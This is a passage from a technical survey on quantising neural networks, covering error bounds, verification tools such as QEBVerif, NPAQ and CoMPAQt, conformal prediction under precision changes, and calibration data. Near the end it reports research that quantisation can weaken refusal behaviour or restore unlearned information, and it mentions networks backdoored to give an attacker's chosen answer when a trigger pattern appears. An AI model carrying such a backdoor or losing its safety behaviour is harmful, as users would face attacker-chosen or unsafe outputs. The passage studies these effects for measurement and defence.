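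Their experiments do support the rule for assigning bits. Their method also gives more bits to experts with unusually variable weights. At an average of 2.5 bits per expert weight, Mixtral 8x7B averaged 68.4% with their method and 67.5% with the best competing method. At 2 bits, the competing method was slightly better, with 62.8% against 62.6%.

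## Checking small quantised networks for every input, or by counting inputs

The earlier theorems give useful bounds by treating inputs, weights or rounding as random. For a small network, software can instead prove a limit on the output error for every input in a region, with no failure probability. The tools in this section track which values each neuron can take given the network's actual weights, which gives tighter limits than multiplying Lipschitz constants.

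### Difference intervals and an exact check

*QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) compares an original network with a version whose weights and activations are both quantised. The user of the tool, also called QEBVerif, picks an input, a radius and a limit. The tool then considers every input whose features are each within the radius of the original values, and tries to prove that the two networks' scores for the chosen answer always differ by less than the limit. The proof takes clipping into account.

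QEBVerif starts with the first layer and calculates, for each neuron, an interval that must contain the difference between its values in the two networks. If a neuron has weights w and bias b in the original network, and w̃ and b̃ in the quantised one, the difference before the activation function is

w̃·d + (w̃ − w)·x + (b̃ − b) + rounding error.

Here x is the neuron's input in the original network and d is the difference between the two networks' inputs to it. The rounding error is at most half an activation step. QEBVerif has intervals for x and d from the previous layer, so it can calculate the largest and smallest possible difference.

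A simpler method, calculating each network's output range separately and subtracting one from the other, can overestimate how much the networks differ. If a neuron's value lies between 0 and 10 in both networks, subtraction allows a difference of up to 10, even if the two values are never more than 0.1 apart.

Zhang, Song and Sun illustrate the method with a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons, one output and 4-bit weights. In one example, each input can take seven values, so we can run the original and quantised networks on all 49 combinations. Their outputs differ by at most 0.152. Difference intervals give an upper bound of 0.245 on this difference, while subtracting the output ranges gives 0.354.

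If the user had asked for a limit of 0.2, the difference intervals would not have proved it, even though it holds. When the intervals fail like this, QEBVerif turns the problem into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. These variables record the rounded activations and whether each neuron is active. A solver then searches the region for an input whose score changes by at least the limit. It either finds one, which refutes the limit, or proves that none exists. With enough time, the solver settles every case, but the time can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

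### How large a network QEBVerif can handle

Zhang, Song and Sun tested networks with 310 to 4,890 neurons, including inputs and outputs, at 4 to 10 bits. The smallest come from ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions. The others classify MNIST digits. For each digit classifier, they took 30 test images, let every pixel change by up to 3 of its 255 brightness levels, and tried five limits, giving 150 tasks. The table shows how many of these tasks the more accurate version of the difference intervals proved on its own.

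| Hidden layers | Parameters | 4 bits | 6 bits | 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer of 100 | 79,500 | 88 | 130 | 136 |
| 2 layers of 100 | 89,600 | 49 | 88 | 108 |
| 3 layers of 100 | 99,700 | 1 | 70 | 86 |
| 2 layers of 512 | 669,700 | 35 | 102 | 128 |
| 4 layers of 1,024 | 3,963,000 | 1 | 22 | 27 |

Depth matters more than size here. QEBVerif proved more limits for the network with two layers of 512 than for the one with three layers of 100 at every precision, although the first has almost seven times as many parameters. Limits are also harder to prove over larger regions. For an 8-bit ACAS Xu network, interval analysis proved 24 of 25 limits at a radius of 3 but only 5 of 25 at a radius of 26.

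In 2,700 tasks, each allowed one hour, the intervals alone proved 60.19% of the limits. Adding the integer program raised the share settled to 88.59%, apparently including limits that it refuted. These tasks excluded the largest digit classifier, because the integer program would have taken too much time and computing power. That classifier has 4 million parameters, more than any other quantised network in this section's studies, and even at 8 bits QEBVerif proved only 18% of the limits for it. Clef, the Cloudflare model with 27 billion parameters, is about 6,800 times larger. QEBVerif also supports only plain feed-forward networks with ReLU activations, so it cannot handle attention.

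Each region around a digit contains up to 7⁷⁸⁴ images, or about 10⁶⁶², far too many to test one by one. But a new handwritten digit will almost never match one of the 30 test images to within 3 levels at every pixel, so the proofs support almost no claim about new images from the evaluation distribution. They also cover only the score of the chosen answer, so they do not rule out another score rising above it.

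### Looser convex bounds

Li, Drummond and Duncan (2020), in *Robust error bounds for quantised and pruned neural networks*, had earlier bounded the worst-case error with a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem. For an input x and its quantised version x̃, they look for the smallest non-negative numbers γ that guarantee

‖output error‖² ≤ γ₀ + γ₁‖x‖² + γ₂‖x̃‖² + γ₃‖x − x̃‖²

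for all inputs in a chosen set. To make the problem convex, they replace each activation function, and the rounding of the inputs, with quadratic inequalities that it always satisfies. Other combinations of values can satisfy the same inequalities even though no input produces them, so the bound may be well above the true maximum.

The method works for several activation functions and for pruning, which sets some weights to zero. However, Li and colleagues ignore clipping and leave the activations of hidden layers unquantised. The running time of such programs grows with the sixth power of the number of neurons, so doubling the number of neurons makes the calculation take 64 times as long. According to Zhang, Song and Sun, the method scales only to networks with up to four hidden layers of about 10 neurons each.

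### Why exact checks are hard

Checking a property of a ReLU network in exact arithmetic is NP-complete. Running the network on an input quickly shows whether that input violates the property, but no known algorithm always finds a violating input quickly. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) proves that the problem is PSPACE-hard for quantised networks. It is therefore at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the problem, however long that takes. Most computer scientists believe that the hardest of these problems are harder than NP-complete ones, although nobody has proved it.

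The proof relies on networks unlike any in use. It converts logical formulas with "for all" and "there exists" into networks whose neurons hold numbers 2^k bits wide, where k is the number of "for all" variables. With 20 such variables, each number has more than a million bits. Under the theorem, this still counts as a small problem, because the width takes only 21 binary digits to write down.

If we fix the width at 8 bits, running the network on a proposed counterexample is quick again, so the problem is no harder than NP-complete. The PSPACE result therefore does not explain why 8-bit networks are difficult to check in practice. Henzinger and colleagues also attribute the difficulty to the activation function. ReLU consists of two straight lines, which suits methods based on linear programming, but its 8-bit version is a step function with 256 levels.

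Even at a fixed width, every known exact method takes exponential time in the worst case. Henzinger and colleagues made one type of check up to about 1,000 times faster. If each additional neuron doubled the work, that speed-up would allow only ten more neurons to be checked in the same time. Many networks are easier to check than the worst case, so the theorem doesn't imply a specific size limit.

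### Counting inputs with NPAQ

A claim about every input is false if even one input violates it, however rare such violations are. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, instead estimate how many inputs have a given property. Their tool, NPAQ, handles binarised networks, whose weights and activations are either +1 or −1.

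In a binarised network, a neuron switches on when enough of its inputs match the signs of its weights, for example when at least two of its three inputs are 1. NPAQ translates these conditions into one logical formula and adds the property of interest, such as "these two networks give different answers". The translation introduces auxiliary variables, so the formula could have more solutions than there are inputs with the property. NPAQ therefore counts only distinct settings of the input variables, which Baluta and colleagues prove avoids overcounting.

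Exact counting is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any logical formula, so NPAQ estimates the number. It uses random hash functions to split the solutions into buckets of roughly equal size, lists every solution in one bucket with a logic solver, and multiplies by the number of buckets. The user chooses the accuracy and the confidence. For example, if the accuracy factor is 1.5 and the estimate is 3 million, the true count is between 2 million and 4.5 million with 95% confidence. This confidence is a probability over the random choice of hash functions, so it needs no assumption about the weights.

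Baluta and colleagues tested 84 networks with 6,280 to 51,410 parameters. Their tool, NPAQ, solved 97.1% of 1,056 formulas, each within 24 hours. NPAQ accepts only binarised networks, so it can compare two of them but not a binarised network with its full-precision original.

### Why a share of all inputs differs from a share of real inputs

Dividing the count by the number of possible inputs gives the property's probability under a uniform distribution, where every input is equally likely. In one of Baluta and colleagues' examples, two networks that take three yes-or-no values disagree only on (0, 1, 1), which is one of eight possible inputs, or 12.5%. In an evaluation, their disagreement rate would equal the share of inputs that were (0, 1, 1), which could be, for example, 50% or zero.

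Two networks could disagree on every image of a handwritten digit and still agree on almost 100% of all possible images. There are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, black-and-white images of 28 × 28 pixels, and almost all look like static. Even if 10¹⁰⁰ of them looked like handwritten digits, digits would make up only one in 10¹³⁶. Text has the same problem, because randomly chosen tokens almost never form a sentence.

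Baluta and colleagues saw a difference of this kind when they tested networks trained to give an attacker's chosen answer whenever an image contains a certain pattern. The attack's success rate on test images could differ significantly from its rate over all possible images with the pattern.

They suggest giving inputs different weights in future work, but this would require a formula for the probability of every possible image or text. Sampling test items from the evaluation distribution needs no formula, but a sample of practical size will usually miss very rare disagreements.

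### Correcting answers at run time

*Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2025) uses an exact bound to decide when to trust a quantised network. For each class, its system, CoMPAQt, considers every possible input that the quantised network assigns to the class and the original does not. It then calculates an upper limit on the quantised network's answer margin over these inputs. If the quantised network's margin on a new input exceeds the limit for the class it predicts, both networks must give the same answer.

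CoMPAQt calculates the limit with a mixed-integer program that contains both networks. Describing a b-bit quantised ReLU exactly would take b + 2 binary variables per neuron, so CoMPAQt instead encloses its staircase-shaped graph in a parallelogram or trapezoid, which takes only one or two. It also adds limits on the differences between matching neurons, as QEBVerif does. Enclosing the graph can only raise the calculated limit, so the guarantee still holds, though the system may be more cautious.

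When the margin is too small, CoMPAQt runs a more precise version of the network. Suppose the limits for a class are 10 at 8 bits, 5 at 12 bits and 1 at 16 bits, and the 8-bit network chooses the class with a margin of 2. CoMPAQt skips the 12-bit network, whose margin would probably be too small as well, and runs the 16-bit one. If the 16-bit margin is also too small, it runs the original network. The final answer therefore always matches the original's.

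Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested networks with two hidden layers of 50 neurons and small convolutional networks. Besides MNIST, they used Adult, which contains census records for predicting income, and Credit, which contains data on credit card defaults. The table shows the share of test inputs on which the 8-bit network agreed with the original, and the share for which CoMPAQt could guarantee agreement. The ranges cover different networks and clipping rules.

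| Data | Actual agreement, 8 bits | Guaranteed, 8 bits | Guaranteed, 12 bits | Guaranteed, 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 96.8–98.8% | 59.6–64.4% | 96.0–96.6% | 99.4–99.8% |
| Credit | 99.5–99.8% | 75.3–80.8% | 94.4–99.0% | 95.7–99.9% |
| MNIST | 98.7–99.0% | 7.1–15.0% | 87.5–94.9% | 98.4–99.6% |

On MNIST, the 8-bit network was almost always right to keep its answer, but CoMPAQt could rarely prove this. Even for these small networks, calculating the limits at 8 bits took about 1.1 hours on average with 32 processor cores.

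When it started at 8 bits, CoMPAQt reduced the computation needed for multiplication at run time to between a fifth and a quarter of the original network's, which was still about twice what the 8-bit network alone needed. For MNIST, starting at 12 bits took less computation because the 8-bit attempt failed so often. The method saves computation but not necessarily memory, since storing the 8-, 12-, 16- and 32-bit versions separately takes 68 bits per weight, more than twice as many as the original.

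A second version of CoMPAQt uses only low-precision networks, trained separately for the same task. It accepts the first one whose margin is large enough. But this shows only that the accepted network agrees with its own full-precision original, which may give a different answer from the network the engineer wanted to reproduce.

The first version supports a much stronger claim about evaluation than the single-layer theorems do. Since it returns the original network's answer for every input, it has the same accuracy on any benchmark. The input distribution affects only how often CoMPAQt has to run the networks that take more computation. When Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen added blur, snow and other distortions to the MNIST images, the average amount of computation barely changed.

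The guarantee assumes that the original network uses exact arithmetic, but real software rounds its results. Henzinger and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which Jia and Rinard exploited such rounding to construct inputs that fooled a network, even though a verifier had proved its exact version robust.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also ran 10,000 flight simulations with small ACAS Xu networks, in which each decision affects the next input. The aircraft's path under the 8-bit networks differed from its path under the originals by 72,104 feet on average. Even at 16 bits, the average difference was 4,669 feet. With CoMPAQt, the paths were identical to those under the originals, and the multiplications took about a sixth of the original computation.

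## When inputs, calibration data or precision differ from those tested

If an original network and its quantised version give the same answers on 1,000 independently drawn test items, we can say with 95% confidence that they disagree on at most 0.3% of inputs from the same distribution. With a higher rate of disagreement, more than 95% of such samples would contain at least one disagreement. If the inputs in use come from a different distribution, or an engineer changes the precision after the test, we need to correct the bound or run a new test.

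### Correcting a bound for new inputs

The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Disagreement between the two networks is one such event, so

P_new(disagree) ≤ P_old(disagree) + TV.

If the distance between the old and new input distributions is 0.05, the bound on the disagreement rate rises from 0.3% to 5.3%. The true rate can be almost that high, reaching up to 5.285% if 95% of the new inputs come from the old distribution and the networks disagree on all of the other 5%.

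A second correction uses likelihood ratios. If no input is more than r times as likely under the new distribution as under the old one, then

P_new(disagree) ≤ r · P_old(disagree).

With r = 10, the bound becomes 3%.

Which correction gives the tighter bound depends on how the inputs change. Suppose programming questions rise from 2% of inputs to 20%, the other categories shrink in proportion, and the questions within each category stay the same. Then r is 10 and the total variation distance is 0.18, so the likelihood-ratio bound is 3% and the total variation bound is 18.3%. But if some of the new inputs could never have occurred under the old distribution, no finite r exists and only total variation gives a bound.

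For text, an engineer can rarely establish either number. A classifier that distinguishes old inputs from new ones gives a lower limit on the total variation distance, but the correction needs an upper limit. Drawing a new sample is usually easier. If the networks agree on all 1,000 independent inputs from the new distribution, the 0.3% bound holds there without correction. This test uses only the two networks' outputs, so the inputs don't need correct answers attached.

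Bounds on average layer error change in a similar way. The likelihood-ratio correction multiplies the mean squared error by r. The total variation correction adds the distance times the largest possible squared error, which can be very large. For the neuron with 4,096 inputs of ±1, the OPTQ theorem limits the root-mean-square error to 73δ. If OPTQ moves the weights about as far as round-to-nearest does, a total variation distance of 0.05 raises this limit to about 274δ, more than the neuron's typical output of 192δ. The bound for stochastic OPTQ needs no correction because it covers any distribution of new inputs.

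Weights or inputs that an adversary has chosen fall outside all these average-case guarantees.

### Small categories within the same distribution

Even if the input distribution doesn't change, the networks can disagree rarely overall but often within a small category. If they disagree on 0.3% of all inputs, they could disagree on 30% of a category that makes up 1% of inputs.

The original test gives only a weak bound for such a category, because about 10 of the 1,000 items would belong to it. If the networks agree on all 10, the 95% upper bound on their disagreement rate in that category is 26%. Lowering the bound to 0.3% takes 1,000 items from the category, again with no disagreements. An engineer would need about 2,530 items from each of 100 categories to get the 0.3% bound for all of them at once, with at most a 5% chance that any of the bounds is wrong.

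Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, show how a change in the mix of categories can break a guarantee on the average. They let a model answer a multiple-choice question only when its confidence exceeded a threshold. They set the threshold on calibration questions, aiming to keep the error rate among answered questions at or below 10% with 95% confidence. They randomly split the 1,172 school science questions in ARC Challenge into calibration and test halves 500 times.

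In one experiment, the calibration set had equal shares of easy, medium and hard questions, while the test set had 50% hard and 17% easy ones. This shift made no question more than 1.5 times as likely to appear. With the shift, the error rate exceeded 10% in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B, 32% for Llama-3.1-8B and 15% for Gemma-3-4B. Without it, the error rate exceeded 10% in 9–11% of trials.

Salem and colleagues defined difficulty by the tested model's own confidence, which could have exaggerated the effect. When they used another model's confidence instead, the error rate still exceeded 10% in 31–39% of trials. Using a separate threshold for each difficulty level reduced that share to 2–7%, though probably largely because the model answered fewer questions. In a later comparison, a single threshold limited errors within each group about as well as their full method when both let the model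 answer the same number of questions.

### Conformal prediction at a different precision

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It can provide a guarantee for a quantised model without needing a bound on the output error.

The method starts with calibration questions whose answers are known. Each question gets a score, for example one minus the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. With 2,500 questions and a 90% target, the threshold is the 2,251st smallest score. For a new question, the prediction set contains every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

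The guarantee requires the new question and the calibration questions to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The score of the new question's correct answer is then equally likely to have any rank among the 2,501 scores, so it falls within the first 2,251 with a probability of at least 90%. This probability is over the draw of both the calibration questions and the new one. The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate, but a poor model produces large sets.

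If an engineer calibrates the threshold at one precision and uses it at another, the argument fails even if the questions come from the same distribution, because quantisation changes the model's probabilities and therefore the distribution of the scores.

Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested this with eight language models of up to about 7 billion parameters and four benchmarks. They ran each model in 16-bit (fp16), 8-bit (int8) and 4-bit (nf4) precision, and combined each precision with four temperatures from 0.5 to 2. A model divides its scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, so a low temperature concentrates probability on the top answers.

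The table shows the share of prediction sets that contained the correct answer when the models ran in nf4 at a temperature of 0.5. The target was 90%, and the figures are averages over the eight models and three random splits of the data.

| Benchmark | Calibrated at the same setting | Average over the 11 other settings | Worst other setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions with up to ten options) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
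| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBPedia-14 (sorting text into 14 topics) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |
| MobileActions (choosing a phone function) | 90.1% | 89.7% | 88.2% |

These averages don't isolate the effect of precision, because only two of the 11 other settings differ in precision alone. Three differ only in temperature, and six differ in both. The MMLU-Pro average could be 63.9% even if changing only the precision had no effect, provided the nine settings with other temperatures averaged 58%. Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that precision and temperature can each reduce coverage alone, but their averages for precision include calibration at other temperatures.

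They also tried the highest of the 12 thresholds at every setting, which allows a rough estimate for individual models. For Gemma-2-2B on MMLU-Pro at a temperature of 0.5, that threshold gave about 90% coverage at 16 and 8 bits, so it was probably close to the thresholds calibrated at those precisions. In nf4 it gave 93.5%. Calibrating at either higher precision and then running the model in nf4 would therefore have made the sets slightly too cautious. The model's average coverage of 66.3% over the 11 other settings must then be due to calibrating at other temperatures.

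For Qwen2.5-3B on DBPedia-14, the direction was reversed. The highest threshold gave 90% coverage in nf4 and about 94% at the other two precisions, so at least one threshold calibrated at a higher precision would have been too low for nf4. An engineer can't assume that a threshold will still give enough coverage after the precision changes.

Using the highest threshold restored the target coverage in nearly all cases but made the sets larger. On MMLU-Pro, the sets were already large even with calibration at the correct setting. They contained between 6.2 and 7.8 answers on average, depending on the model, and a guarantee that the correct answer is among that many options is valid but not very informative.

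Salem and colleagues tested the safer procedure of calibrating at the precision in use by repeating their ARC Challenge experiment at 16, 8 and 4 bits, without the shift in difficulty. Each cell in the table gives the results in that order.

| Model | Questions answered | Error rate among answers | Trials with an error rate above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9 / 81.3 / 75.6% | 7.0 / 7.0 / 6.9% | 11 / 8 / 9% |
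| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5 / 70.2 / 61.8% | 6.7 / 6.8 / 6.5% | 9 / 11 / 8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4 / 20.7 / 5.8% | 5.4 / 4.5 / 2.5% | 9 / 11 / 15% |

The average error rate stayed below 10% at every precision. Quantisation mainly made the models answer fewer questions, and accuracy on the full test predicted this drop poorly. Going from 16 to 4 bits lowered accuracy by 2.8 to 3.7 points in all three models, but Gemma answered 80% fewer questions while the other two answered 11% fewer.

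The last column exceeds the 5% the method is meant to allow, at both 4 and 16 bits. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration sample, but they use the Clopper–Pearson bound, an exact upper limit on an error rate calculated from the number of errors in a sample, which is valid at any sample size for a threshold chosen in advance. A more likely cause is that they test 100 thresholds and keep the most permissive one that passes, without correcting for the repeated tests. They also measure the error rate on a finite test half, so the measured rate can exceed 10% by chance even if the true rate is lower.

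They recommend recalibrating after every change of precision, but they did not test keeping the old threshold after such a change. They did test this for a change of prompt. When Qwen3-4B was prompted to reason step by step, the threshold from the default prompt led to an error rate of 20.3%. Recalibrating reduced the error rate to 6.7%, but the share of questions answered fell from 67% to 36%.

Recalibration needs labelled questions, though not many. With 25 answered questions and no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 11.3%. Certifying an error rate of at most 10% takes at least 29 answered questions.

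### Which text to use for calibration

Algorithms such as OPTQ also need calibration data, but they use it to choose the rounded weights instead of a threshold. OPTQ's adjustments to the weights can increase the error on inputs unlike the calibration text, such as source code or another language.

Findings differ on how much the choice of calibration data matters in practice. Williams and Aletras (2023), in *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning*, tested several compression methods, datasets, tasks and models and found "substantial variations in downstream task performance" between calibration sets. Earlier work had suggested that the choice made little difference. According to Singh, a 2024 study by Paglieri and colleagues found that the effect was diminishing on modern models.

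The two findings may differ only because the studies tested different models. Singh adds that neither study measured the gap between two quantisation methods. That gap can be small enough for even a minor effect of calibration data on average accuracy to matter. In his experiment, changing only the calibration sample drawn from one corpus reversed the ranking of OPTQ and another 4-bit method, AWQ, in 5 of 8 comparisons.

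It is also unclear which text would be representative. *Self-calibration for Language Model Quantization and Pruning* (2024) notes that the developers' training data may be unavailable to sample from. It proposes generating calibration text with the model itself, and compares this with using real and synthetic datasets. An engineer can generate as many separate passages as needed, which makes it easier to meet the OPTQ theorem's requirement of independent inputs. However, the resulting guarantee would cover text like the model's own, and users' prompts may look quite different.

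The same paper notes research on language-specific calibration data for multilingual models. If the calibration set contains only English, text in other languages never occurs under the calibration distribution, so the likelihood-ratio correction gives no bound for those languages, even if the quantised model does well on English benchmarks.

### Refusal and other safety behaviour

Requests that a model should refuse make up a small part of most evaluations. Suppose they are 1% of a test, and quantisation lowers the refusal rate on them from 98% to 88%. The model now complies with six times as many harmful requests, but the overall score falls by only 0.1 percentage points.

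Studies have found that quantisation can weaken or strengthen a chat model's safety behaviour. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) lists six audits of refusal from 2024 to 2026 and reports that whether quantisation increases or reduces refusal depends on the model and method. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that quantisation can weaken a model's tendency to refuse or strengthen it by accident. It cites a 2024 finding by Hong and colleagues that moderate 4-bit quantisation sometimes preserves or improves trustworthiness.

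A model may refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, so more refusals are not always an improvement. If quantisation makes a model refuse fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones, its overall refusal rate may stay the same. Measuring refusals separately for the two kinds of request would reveal the change.

Average scores have not reliably predicted the effects of quantisation. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites a finding by Kharinaev and colleagues that quantisation can remove safety behaviour learned in training while perplexity stays low. The paper attributes this to quantisation algorithms minimising the error in a layer's output, which does not measure safety.

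A comparison before and after quantisation can also exaggerate the effect. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* cites studies in which safety judgements changed between random seeds and temperatures. Repeated runs of the original model would show how much these judgements vary without quantisation. The paper adds that none of the earlier audits compared quantisation with other weight changes of the same size. Their results therefore don't show whether rounding is more harmful than other changes of that size.

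Quantisation can also undo a deliberate change to a model. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* reports a 2025 experiment by Zhang and others (not the team that analysed OPTQ) on models trained to forget sensitive information. After quantisation, the models could recover up to 83% of it. Rounding can explain this. If the training moves a weight from 0.234 to 0.226 and the quantisation step is 0.1, both values round to 0.2 and the change is lost.
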